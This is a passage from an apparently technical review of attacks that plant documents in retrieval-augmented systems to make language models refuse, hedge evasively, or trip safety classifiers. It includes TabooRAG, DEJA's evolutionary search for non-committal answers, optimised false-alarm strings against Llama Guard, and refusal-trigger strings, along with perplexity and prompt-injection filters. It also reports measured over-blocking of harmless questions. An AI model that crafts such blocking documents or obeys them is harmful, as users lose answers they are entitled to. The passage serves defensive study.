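Producing a TabooRAG document takes nine model calls and about 17,000 tokens on average, compared with 3.5 million tokens for a document from Shafran and colleagues' search. PoisonedRAG needs even less computation, using three calls and about 1,000 tokens to produce its five documents.

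### Results on nine models

Li and colleagues compared six attacks on nine models, with 200 questions from each of three datasets. Two of the attacks, PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, originally planted false answers, so the researchers changed the goal of both to triggering a safety refusal. AuthChain, like TabooRAG, plants a single document. For the jamming attack, they used Shafran and colleagues' search with a safety refusal as the target. The table shows the ASR on NQ, averaged over five runs.

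| Model | TabooRAG | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain | WDoS | Jamming | MutedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.6% | 45.6% | 37.4% | 40.8% | 63.7% | 74.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 69.6% | 39.4% | 40.7% | 38.4% | 49.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 51.4% | 42.7% | 43.1% | 21.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% | 34.4% | 29.0% | 41.1% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.2% | 40.9% | 24.8% | 38.0% | 29.8% | 13.1% |
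| Qwen3.5-35B | 69.3% | 45.6% | 27.0% | 35.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2% | 44.3% | 27.5% | 37.6% | 29.7% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.8% | 24.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 42.8% | 26.1% | 25.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 8B, from 2024, is the oldest model here and the only one on which MutedRAG and jamming beat TabooRAG. The older attacks are much less effective on the newer models, while TabooRAG works about as well or better.

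On HotpotQA, however, WDoS, the false safety warning, had the highest success rate on eight of the nine models, reaching 99.0% on Ministral and Gemma. TabooRAG had the highest rate only on GPT-5.2, though it led in 17 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

The false warning works only if it gets into the knowledge base. When Li and colleagues screened new uploads for prompt injection with Prompt-Guard-86M, WDoS almost stopped working. The next table shows the nine models' average results without and with this screening.

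| Attack | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 68.3% → 66.1% | 57.5% → 56.7% | 72.9% → 63.5% |
| PoisonedRAG | 43.7% → 31.1% | 31.6% → 24.5% | 50.1% → 20.0% |
| AuthChain | 31.1% → 25.8% | 34.8% → 31.3% | 57.2% → 48.5% |
| WDoS | 37.1% → 3.7% | 18.2% → 2.0% | 95.0% → 3.9% |
| Jamming | 32.9% → 6.9% | 27.6% → 2.9% | 30.8% → 11.8% |
| MutedRAG | 19.5% → 5.3% | 13.7% → 2.2% | 20.9% → 9.4% |

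With screening, TabooRAG had the highest success rate in all 27 combinations. It averaged 62.1%, against 37.1% for the best rival in each combination. The paper reports this 25-point difference as a 67.3% gain, which is relative to the rivals' average. But on HotpotQA with Llama, Ministral and Gemma, AuthChain came within two points of TabooRAG, which is no more than the usual variation between runs.

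After the usual exclusions, the GPT-5.2 results rest on fewer than 200 questions per dataset. The percentages are consistent with 108 questions on NQ, 153 on MS-MARCO and 65 on HotpotQA. The 76.3% on NQ therefore has a margin of error of about eight points either way. That is too small to cast doubt on TabooRAG's lead on NQ, but it makes small differences between set-ups hard to interpret.

TabooRAG can work even when the retrieved documents include the right answer. In a test on NQ, Li and colleagues expanded the retrieved set to include every document known to contain the answer. PoisonedRAG's success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, but TabooRAG's stayed at about 78%. On Qwen3-32B, TabooRAG's success rate fell from 65.1% to 52.7%, so the added documents help some models.

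Replacing the operator's prompt with one that stresses safety raised TabooRAG's success rate on NQ from 61.6% to 81.0% on Llama 3 8B and from 64.4% to 74.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered it from 69.3% to 56.8% on Qwen3.5-35B. COVER found a similar split between models.

### Do models share the same criteria for refusing?

Li and colleagues attribute TabooRAG's success on untested models to what they call alignment homogeneity. They argue that safety-trained models have overlapping risk categories and refusal criteria, so a document that makes one model refuse will often make others refuse too. If this is right, an operator gains little protection by switching to another company's model.

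Their main evidence is a transfer test on NQ, in which each of the nine models served in turn as the surrogate. The table shows part of the results.

| Surrogate | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 57.5% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.2% | 43.8% | 63.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.6% | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.3% |
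| GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 53.4% | 65.1% | 90.7% |

Averaged over all nine surrogates and nine targets, the documents blocked 70.5% of questions on the surrogate model and 63.3% on the other models. The blocking rate therefore fell only about seven percentage points when the attack moved to an unknown model, whereas Shafran and colleagues' documents mostly stopped working when moved to another model.

This is strong evidence that the attack transfers, but much weaker evidence about why it does. GPT-5.2 wrote all of these documents, and the surrogate's main role was to decide when a draft was good enough. Documents written by Qwen3-32B had similar averages of 66.5% and 63.0%, so the choice of writer isn't the whole explanation. But Li and colleagues don't report results for first drafts that no surrogate had tested, so the contribution of the surrogate's own refusals is unknown.

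A second test asked whether the same question-and-document pairs blocked different models. Two models that each fail on most questions will often fail together by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two models have the same outcome, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the models agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.249 across pairs of models, while random reshuffling gave values between about −0.02 and 0.02.

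Suppose an attack blocks 66% of questions on each of two models. By chance, their outcomes would match on about 55% of questions (0.66² + 0.34²). With a kappa of 0.249, they would match on about 66%, a modest increase, and still differ on about a third.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each model's outcomes from those of other model families. They paired questions that the attack blocked on the target model with questions that it didn't. In about 80% of pairs, the attack had also blocked the first question on a larger share of the models from other families, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure ranged from 63% to 94% across models and datasets. In a related analysis of 330 cases, a single shared pattern accounted for 36.6% of the variation in outcomes, and all nine models contributed to it in the same direction. The pattern remained when the researchers kept only one model per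 family.

Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to explain the overlap. A classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in the question and document predicted outcomes no better than chance within each model and dataset. But it had only about 160 pairs to learn from, and counting words can't measure how convincing a document is.

In these tests, some attacks were more effective than others on most models. Shared refusal criteria would produce that result, but so would differences in how well GPT-5.2 wrote each document. All nine models also received the same competing documents. If those documents answered a question poorly, every model may have been close to answering "I don't know" even without the planted text.

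### Trust and abstention as rival explanations

The models may all tend to believe official-looking text. In the songwriter example, the model attributed its refusal to advisories that the document had made up. A model that believes such a document could reasonably refuse even if its criteria for harm differ from other models' criteria.

Results from the same paper partly support this. On MS-MARCO, the original PoisonedRAG, whose documents have no safety content, made the nine models give its false answer between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time. TabooRAG's success rates on that dataset ranged more widely, from 46.0% to 68.5%. The models, which come from six families, therefore varied no more in accepting planted facts than in refusing over planted risks.

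In another experiment, authoritative detail mainly helped documents get past a filter for implausible documents. When Li and colleagues removed the dates and named files or events, the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-5.2 fell from 75.0% to 11.1%, but the share of documents that passed the filter also fell, from 96.3% to 14.8%. Dividing each ASR by the share that passed gives about 78% for detailed documents and 75% for plain ones. The 75% comes from about 16 documents, which may have been the most convincing of the plain ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether models also defer to authoritative detail.

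The effect of fluent text also varies between models. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a single document that states the correct answer, denies it and offers a false one. This was the most successful attack on Mistral-7B with all three datasets, but other attacks did better on some other models. This suggests that models don't share a general tendency to accept confident documents.

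The planted document could also make the model abstain because the evidence seems unreliable, and the reply about tea reads that way. Li and colleagues' best evidence against this is that nearly all of the "I don't know" replies they tested became explicit refusals when that phrase was removed from the prompt. Adding documents with the right answer also rarely got GPT-5.2 to answer, so missing information can't be the main cause. Neither result rules out abstention over unreliable evidence, because the paper counts any statement of being unable to answer as a refusal.

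Li and colleagues measured the models' activations along the refusal direction. In all five open models, many prompts with a TabooRAG document scored on the harmful side of the dividing point. This included the more capable models, where the older attacks' scores had shifted toward the harmless side.

That pattern fits a safety refusal better than simple obedience to an instruction, but it doesn't exclude abstention. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions about things the model can't know, using pairs of questions that differed in one key phrase to reduce the influence of other wording. In Qwen3-4B, pushing the activations along one of these directions also changed how often the model declined the other kinds of question, which indicates that the directions share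 a component. A high score on the refusal direction could therefore partly reflect doubt about the evidence.

Li and colleagues didn't test a document about an equally grim subject that gave no reason to withhold the answer, so the score may also reflect the document's alarming words. Ordinary over-refusals seem different inside a model. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), wrongly refused prompts in Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to answered prompts for the same task instead of moving to a separate refusal region. TabooRAG's prompts may score higher because they actually describe harm.

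Removing the direction for safety refusals would be a better test than measuring it. When Joad and colleagues did this, most safety refusals disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. If TabooRAG's refusals disappeared too, they would probably be safety refusals, but if a large share remained, abstention would be the better explanation.

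Changing the invented reason would test the role of trust. One version of a document could say that publishing the answer puts someone in danger. Another, just as official, could say that an archive is still checking its records, which is close to what DEJA does. If both versions blocked the same questions on the same models, the claim of danger would add little to the attack.

### DEJA and the answer that never commits

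Zhang and colleagues presented DEJA, short for Deceptive Evolutionary Jamming Attack, at the ACL conference in July 2026. DEJA tries to cause a soft failure, in which the system gives a fluent, on-topic answer that doesn't resolve the question. One test question was where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. Without an attack, the system answered Bass Lake, California. With the planted document in its prompt, it named Bass Lake and two other lakes, cited a non-existent standards body on conflicting records, and advised the user to consult several sources.

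To measure this, Zhang and colleagues defined an answer utility score from 1 to 5. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, assigns the score based on whether the reply solves the problem, how specific its facts are and how much of it is useful information.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4.0–5.0 | Answers the question, perhaps with some padding |
| 3.6–3.9 | Gives relevant background but lacks important details |
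| 2.0–3.5 | Soft failure: stays on topic but avoids the key facts |
| 1.0–1.9 | Hard failure: refuses or reports too little information |

DEJA builds each document from the question, a linking passage and a main text that undermines the answer. A model first chooses one of six approaches to suit the question. The document might claim that sources conflict, that the matter is subjective, that rules restrict the information, that the answer depends on hidden factors, that the records are incomplete, or that the answer depends on the user's circumstances.

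The attack then improves the main text over several generations. In each one, a model revises or combines the best candidates, the target model answers with the new versions, and the judge scores its replies. A candidate's fitness depends on the reply's utility score *u*:

$$F(u) = \frac{1}{D(u) + 0.01}, \qquad D(u) = \begin{cases} 1.5\,|u - 3| & \text{if } u > 3.5 \\ |u - 3| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

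A reply scoring 2.8 is 0.2 from the target of 3, which gives a fitness of about 4.8. A flat refusal scoring 1 gets about 0.5, and a useful answer scoring 4 gets about 0.7. The search therefore moves away from both refusals and good answers. It took three to five generations on average and 2 to 3.5 minutes per document. Unlike TabooRAG's standard method, it tests drafts on the target model, although the documents also work on other models.

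The main test used 100 questions from each of three datasets, including FiQA, which covers financial advice. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions whose normal answers scored at least 4. They also raised *k* from 5 to 6 during attacks so that the planted document wouldn't displace a genuine one. Each cell gives the soft-failure rate, then the hard-failure rate, with the GTR-base retriever.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral 7B |
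|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 92.3% / 1.0% | 88.2% / 1.9% | 81.8% / 0.0% |
| FiQA | 98.5% / 0.0% | 97.8% / 0.0% | 94.4% / 0.0% |
| HotpotQA | 79.9% / 13.7% | 82.1% / 14.5% | 82.1% / 4.5% |

DEJA sometimes differs from simpler attacks more in the kind of failure it causes than in how many. On HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B, a simple planted instruction to be evasive caused soft failures on 16.2% of questions and hard failures on 78.6%, for a total of about 95%, slightly higher than DEJA's 94%. An attacker who only wants to suppress an answer would do as well with the instruction, if no filter caught it.

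The soft-failure rate depends on which model scores the replies. Four judge models gave rates between 80.8% and 90.9% for the same set-up, and the highest came from GPT-4.1 mini, which had also guided the search. People scored 50 replies from each dataset, and their scores broadly agreed with GPT-4.1 mini's, with correlations of about 0.8.

Some soft failures also occurred when the retriever did not return the planted document. When Zhang and colleagues left the copied question out of their HotpotQA documents, the retriever returned 71.0% of the documents and the soft-failure rate was 74.4%, so at least three percentage points must have another cause, such as random variation in the replies or the scoring. This background rate is too small to explain the main results, but it matters when comparing attacks with similar scores.

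The attack is weaker on some newer models. Soft-failure rates were 79–100% for Llama 3 8B, but 53–54% on NQ and 41–44% on HotpotQA for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Rates also varied among commercial models. In the next table, the rows show the model used to build the documents, and the columns show the soft-failure rate on each target.

| Built with | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
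|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 67.0% | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 76.5% | 62.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8% | 94.0% | 34.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69.4% | 74.2% | 58.1% |

The paper doesn't name the dataset behind this table, but the percentages for Llama-2-7B's documents are consistent with the number of questions in FiQA. DEJA did best on FiQA, perhaps because questions about money easily draw cautious answers, so transfer may be weaker for plain factual questions. All the commercial models are also well behind those in use in December 2026.

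Even so, DEJA's documents about disputed or incomplete records also work on models from several companies without describing any danger, which weakens the case for alignment homogeneity as an explanation specific to TabooRAG. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different models and measures, and because one of DEJA's six approaches, invented disclosure rules, closely resembles TabooRAG's legal risks. Success rates for each approach would show whether that one transfers better than the rest.

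### Is hedging a safety behaviour?

Zhang and colleagues argue that DEJA turns safety training against the model, because developers train models to hedge when they are uncertain. This is plausible if safety includes not stating falsehoods, but the results count against it if safety means only refusing harmful requests. The planted documents mostly raise doubts about the evidence, and standard safety classifiers found almost no refusals in the replies. In this report's terms, the behaviour is closer to abstention than to a safety refusal.

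The experiments don't establish that safety training causes the hedging. That would require comparing versions of the same model before and after such training, or removing the refusal direction and checking whether the hedging stopped. Some of the hedging may also come from the model doing what the document says. The document about *The Great Outdoors* ends by stating how responses should handle the ambiguity, which is close to an instruction.

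When two sources disagree and the model can't tell which is reliable, it is right to hedge by reporting the disagreement. In the film example, the model's mistake was giving an invented organisation as much weight as the documents that named Bass Lake. Training the model to hedge less wouldn't correct that, and it could make attacks that plant false answers more effective, because the model would more readily pick one side of an invented dispute.

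## Safety classifiers outside the model as a point of failure

The attacks described so far target the language model that writes the answer. Many systems also run a separate safety classifier, which reads a block of text and labels it, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". Other software must then act on that label. The language model has more options than the classifier, because it can decline part of a request, explain why, or ignore an alarming passage and answer from the others.

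According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier intervenes, generation stops and the reply carries a refusal code and the policy category. Researchers could use that code to count the two kinds of refusal separately. A reply stopped by a classifier still counts as a successful response, so an operator who monitors only error rates won't notice it.

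### Three ways to handle one flagged passage

Suppose the retriever returns five passages for the question of how many seasons *Goliath* has. Two give the number, two describe the cast, and the fifth is an attacker's alarming text, which a classifier would flag.

| Design | What the model receives | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole request | Nothing | An error or a standard refusal |
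| Drop the flagged passage | The other four passages | The number of seasons |
| Check only the final answer | All five passages | The number of seasons, unless the model refuses or repeats the alarming text |

Microsoft says its Azure OpenAI service blocks the request and returns an error when a prompt or an answer exceeds the severity threshold for a category of harm. Google Cloud describes filters that can block a prompt before it reaches Gemini. If an application puts all the retrieved passages into the prompt, such a filter presumably judges them together with the question, so it can't remove a single passage.

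With *NeMo Guardrails*, an operator can reject one retrieved passage and keep the rest. Amazon's Bedrock service checks only the question and the generated answer, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses*. A blocking document can't trigger Bedrock's question filter, but it still reaches the model, which may refuse to answer on its own.

Application code can determine whether one flagged document blocks a whole request. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a classifier for prompt injection, returns a separate verdict for each document and lets the application decide how to respond. Mozilla.ai publishes software that connects applications to this service. Its manual page *Azure Prompt Shields* explains that the software keeps the separate verdicts but also combines them into one overall result, which is a fail if any document contains an attack. An application that checks only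 the overall result will reject the whole request instead of filtering out the flagged document.

Rejecting the whole request is sometimes reasonable. In an example from Microsoft, a medical assistant that finds a dangerous prompt or document gives no answer and sends the patient to a human professional. An unsafe answer could do more harm there than a delay. Rejection also makes sense for a system that can send email or move money, since one planted instruction may mean other documents are hostile too. However, this policy lets anyone who can get one document flagged block the answer.

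### False alarms without an attacker

Rejecting the whole request also multiplies ordinary mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags each passage with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm among *k* passages is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With *p* at 1%, a system that retrieves five passages would block 4.9% of harmless questions, and one that retrieves 20 would block 18.2%.

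The religious collections in COVER show the same effect with real documents. The share of questions with a flagged segment grew from under 1% at *k* = 1 to about 11% at *k* = 20. If the researchers had rejected every request with a flagged segment, scholars would have lost about one answer in nine at *k* = 20. Dropping only the flagged segments would have allowed answers to most of those questions, but it would also have removed genuine sources, sometimes including the one the scholar needed.

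Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial service, refused to answer two questions about television shows when Shafran and colleagues tested it in a RAG system. Its filter for sexually explicit content blocked the question about *Sex and the City*, perhaps because of the word "sex", but the question about *That '70s Show* contains no explicit wording. Retrieved passages about the characters' relationships may have contributed. Two examples can't show how often this happens.

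### Short texts that make a classifier raise the alarm

An attacker can also cause false alarms deliberately. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short texts that make a safeguard flag any legitimate request they accompany. Their attacker doesn't use retrieval. In one version, the attacker inserts the text into the prompt template on a user's computer, by exploiting a software vulnerability or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. The text then accompanies every request. In the other, the attacker corrupts the safeguard by adding bad examples to its training data.

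For the template attack, the search starts from an openly harmful prompt and then repeatedly replaces or deletes words. With access to the safeguard's internals, the attacker looks for the added text *a* with the lowest value of

$$L(a) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \text{CE}\big(f(m \oplus a),\, t\big) + w_1\,\text{len}(a)^2 + w_2\,\text{sim}(a, a_0)$$

*M* is a set of harmless requests, *f* is the safeguard and *t* is the response it gives to unsafe content. The first term, a cross-entropy, is low when the safeguard is likely to give that response. The other two terms penalise the text's length and its similarity to the original harmful prompt $a_0$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The resulting text has lost most of its harmful meaning but still triggers the safeguard.

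The table shows the share of harmless requests blocked, by where the text appears. For the last column, the researchers also banned a list of toxic words. Vicuna-7B is a chat model, so its figures measure its own trained refusals.

| Safeguard | At the end | At the start | Random position | Random position, no toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
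| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% | 81.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% | 88.5% |

The texts averaged between 22 and 77 characters. Zhang, Xiong and Mao call them seemingly safe, but some are garbled strings containing recognisable pieces of alarming words. A reader wouldn't mistake them for a harmful request but might well notice that they look out of place in a template. The newest of the three Llama Guard versions was the easiest to fool, so better detection of harmful content evidently didn't make it more resistant to false alarms.

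When attackers had no access to the model's internals, the attack blocked 51–87% of requests on Llama Guard 3, 16–53% on GPT-3.5 and 12–16% on GPT-4o. Texts built for Llama Guard 3 also blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons in steps. They didn't test this explanation, and it is doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't routinely reason before it answers.

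The training attack used just ten poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests. When 20 examples taught it to refuse only if an ordinary-looking trigger sentence was present, it refused 77.8%. GPT-4o refused 2.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

Two existing defences against jailbreaks did more harm than good. Randomly altering the input and adding text optimised to counteract an attack both reduced the attack's success rate on the Llama Guard models, but not below 40%. With these defences, the safeguards caught less than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao therefore recommend ordinary protection against malware and phishing, and a manual check when many requests fail.

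### Would it work from a retrieved document?

These results carry over to RAG only under three conditions. The retriever has to return the attacker's text, which is probably the easy part for an attacker who can copy the question. The classifier has to check retrieved passages, which Bedrock's guardrails don't do. The attacker also needs a copy of the classifier or a way to test drafts on it, because the texts transferred poorly to GPT-4o.

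The attacker's text must then still work when surrounded by much more material. The attack was less successful when the text was placed at random positions and when requests were longer, and even the longest requests had only about 3,000 characters. Five retrieved passages can easily exceed that length, and the attacker doesn't control their order.

If the classifier checks each passage separately, the other passages can't dilute the planted text, but the application can drop the flagged passage and continue. The attacker does best against a system that checks passages separately and rejects the whole request if any passage fails. Nobody appears to have tested these short texts against such a system.

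### How retrieved documents change verdicts

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested what ordinary documents do to classifiers. They gave five models a question alone and then the same question with five Wikipedia passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard. The other two were OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers prompted to act as classifiers. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of questions *x* in a dataset *X* for which the verdict *g* changes:

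$$\text{FR} = \frac{|\{x \in X : g(x) \neq g(x_{\text{RAG}})\}|}{|X|}$$

Here $x_{\text{RAG}}$ is the question with its passages. A flip can correct a mistake or introduce one.

On 6,795 harmful questions, the verdict flipped in 3–24% of cases, depending on the classifier, averaging 10.9%. On average, 72% of the flips were new mistakes, in which the classifier marked safe a harmful question it had flagged before. When the classifiers judged answers instead, adding the passages to the question changed 8.4% of verdicts on average.

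The results for harmless questions matter more here. She et al. tested 1,569 of them from XSTest and OR-Bench. The passages flipped about 14% of verdicts, causing false alarms on roughly 5% of the questions and removing them on roughly 9%. Both test suites consist of questions that resemble dangerous ones, so the rates for everyday questions are probably lower.

Ordinary passages therefore pushed verdicts towards "safe" overall. She and colleagues suggest that classifiers associate encyclopedic text with harmless content. If so, the genuine passages in a prompt make it harder for an attacker to trigger a false alarm. A fluent document that describes a danger, like those in TabooRAG, might push verdicts towards "unsafe", but the study used no planted or alarming documents. To test this, researchers could take a harmless question with five ordinary passages, replace one passage with a blocking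 document, and count how often the verdict changes to "unsafe".

Adding a single retrieved passage caused most of the flips in the classifiers' judgments, and going up to ten added few more. Telling the classifiers to ignore retrieved documents reduced the flip rate on harmful questions for three of the five, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips were mistakes.

More reasoning reduced GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by only 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on answers. GPT-oss-20B often used up its token limit while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Mozilla.ai's software treats an unreadable reply from Prompt Shields as a fail. A system that applied the same rule to GPT-oss-20B's missing verdicts would reject about a fifth of these requests.

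### Malware that set off real guardrails

There is better evidence that planted text can stop commercial services, but it comes from malware scanning. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, analysed a malicious JavaScript package for the security company JFrog. The package's main file opened with text styled as a request involving classified weapons documents, followed by the harmful code. Cohen gave the same file to several models through chat websites, APIs, a coding agent and a local installation.

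Guardrails blocked the analysis in every Claude set-up and in Gemini's API. Gemini's chat website, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model all read the file and identified the malware. In the blocked cases, Cohen sometimes saw the model start to describe the suspicious code before a refusal replaced its unfinished answer. The model could evidently do the task, but a separate layer stopped it.

The test covered one file and the settings of June 2026. Cohen doesn't report a run without the planted text, so the malicious code itself may have helped trigger the guardrails. That matters for RAG because a blocking document would normally contain no malware.

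Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes a prediction from an analysis of a similar file that embedding forbidden text will work on scanners that don't clearly mark the file as untrusted data. Such marking may keep a model from obeying planted instructions, but it may do little to stop a separate classifier from flagging the file if that classifier checks the whole input for dangerous content, whoever wrote it.

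### Test strings that force a refusal

The test string that once stopped Claude models came from Anthropic's documentation, which included it in September 2025 so that developers could check how their software handled a classifier refusal.

Aphyr, a website owner, put a refusal-triggering string in web pages and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended the chat after reading them, but only if the string was formatted as code. *The Refusal String Attack* describes a case in which someone posted the string on an AI agent's Wikipedia talk page, which anyone with an account can edit.

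One such document could also block later, unrelated questions. Chat applications usually resend the earlier conversation with each new message, so the string went back to the classifier every time. Frichette points out that the refusals continued until the application removed the string from the stored history, and that a shared conversation could fail for everyone in it.

The string no longer appeared in Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* in May 2026, and Frichette reports that it had stopped working by then. The classifiers are still in use, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists several Claude models that have them, including Opus 5.5. It also says that another Claude model can usually answer a request that a classifier has declined.

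## Detecting and removing blocking documents

An operator who can recognise a blocking document can keep it out of the knowledge base or drop it before it reaches the model. Most detection methods researchers have tested look for a by-product of the attack, such as garbled text or a planted instruction, so they miss attacks that don't produce one.

### Improbable text

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of *n* tokens,

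$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

where $p_1$ is the probability that the model gives the first token, $p_2$ the probability that it gives the second after reading the first, and so on. If every token has a probability of 1/16, the perplexity is 16. A filter rejects documents that score above a chosen threshold.

Perplexity filtering works well against blocking documents built by trial-and-error search. Shafran and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to measure the perplexity of about 680 of these documents and 250 genuine documents from Natural Questions (NQ). The blocking documents averaged 290.64, compared with 15.93 for the genuine ones, because the search produces tokens that rarely follow one another in ordinary writing. Documents that simply tell the model to refuse don't have unusually high perplexity, so the filter would miss them.

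MutedRAG's documents consist of ordinary words, but they switch abruptly from the user's question to an unrelated forbidden request, which makes the words after the switch hard to predict. Suo and colleagues found that they could detect these documents by their high perplexity, measured with GPT-2. Documents with the same opening but a continuation written by GPT-4 had lower perplexity, and the researchers suggest that an attacker could use GPT-4 to make the switch less abrupt.

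Fluent blocking documents usually pass perplexity filters. In Li and colleagues' tests, the perplexity scores of TabooRAG's documents overlapped with those of genuine documents. For DEJA, Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUC, here the chance that a random planted document has a higher perplexity than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama-2-7B as the scoring model, the AUC was 0.548 on NQ, 0.760 on HotpotQA and 0.197 on FiQA, a dataset of financial questions. On FiQA, the planted documents usually had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity documents would tend to remove genuine documents first. Rejecting low-perplexity documents would work better on FiQA, but on HotpotQA it would tend to remove genuine documents first.

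Averaging perplexity over a whole document can also hide a short garbled passage. RAGuard, the detector proposed in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), therefore splits each document into two parts. It computes the logarithm of perplexity for each part and flags the document if either score is unusually high or if the two scores differ unusually. If the first half scores 3 and the second 6, the average of 4.5 might look normal, but the difference of 3 would stand out. This should help detect abrupt joins, but a document that a model has written in one consistent style has few such differences for the detector to pick up.

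### Exact duplicates

Suo and colleagues also tried removing duplicates with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint. Identical texts get the same fingerprint, but changing a single character changes it. Each MutedRAG document opens with a different question, so no two fingerprints matched, and the attack success rate (ASR) on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 94.7%.

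Comparing parts of documents would probably work better. The black-box attack on HotpotQA used 4,232 documents but only 100 forbidden requests, all in the same framing, so each ending appeared about 42 times on average. A filter that fingerprints passages separately could find these repeats, although it would also flag licence notices and standard disclaimers. It wouldn't help against an attacker who plants only one document or has a model write each one from scratch.

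### Planted instructions

In Li and colleagues' tests, screening uploads for prompt injection with Prompt-Guard-86M nearly stopped WDoS, the false safety warning, and greatly weakened MutedRAG. It hardly affected TabooRAG, whose documents contain no instructions. Jamming documents also contain no instructions, but the classifier stopped most of them, probably because their garbled strings resemble jailbreak prompts.

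The experiment measured how much screening helps, but not how many genuine documents it rejects, because the researchers screened only the attackers' uploads and not the existing collection. An operator who screens every upload would lose some genuine documents.

### Relevance, plausibility and fake news

Li and colleagues tested several other filters against TabooRAG, with GPT-5.2 as the target model. The table shows the ASR with each one.

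| Defence | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
| Prompt-Guard on uploads | 73.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Prompt-Guard on retrieved documents | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Relevance check | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Plausibility check | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news classifier | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |

For the relevance check, GPT-5.2 scored each retrieved document's relevance to the question from 0 to 1, and the system dropped those below 0.5. This would catch off-topic text, but TabooRAG's documents have to be relevant to reach the top-k.

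The plausibility check and the fake-news classifier screened documents before they entered the knowledge base. The plausibility check used a small language model to determine whether "plausible" or "fabricated" better described a text. The fake-news classifier was trained on news articles labelled as real or fake. The researchers set both thresholds so that about 95% of genuine passages from the three datasets would pass.

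On NQ, 96.3% of the TabooRAG documents passed the plausibility check. The check rejected a slightly smaller share of these planted documents than of genuine ones, so it did no better than discarding documents at random.

The fake-news classifier had the largest effect on NQ but almost none on MS-MARCO. Li and colleagues suggest that MS-MARCO's varied web searches lead to planted documents that read less like news. If so, the classifier depends heavily on style, and an attacker could evade it by writing in another style.

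Filtering the retrieved documents with Prompt-Guard slightly raised the attack success rate on NQ and MS-MARCO. Li and colleagues explain that a filter can remove genuine evidence and leave the blocking document in place. The increases alone are weak evidence for this explanation. The larger one, 2.7 points on MS-MARCO, amounts to about four questions, and TabooRAG's results there typically varied by about two points between runs.

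On all three datasets, the attack success rate was higher when Prompt-Guard checked retrieved documents than when it checked only new uploads. Prompt-Guard should classify a planted document the same way in both cases, so the difference most likely comes from the genuine documents. Screening uploads left all the genuine documents in place, and the retriever still returned a full set of five documents.

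### Rewording the question

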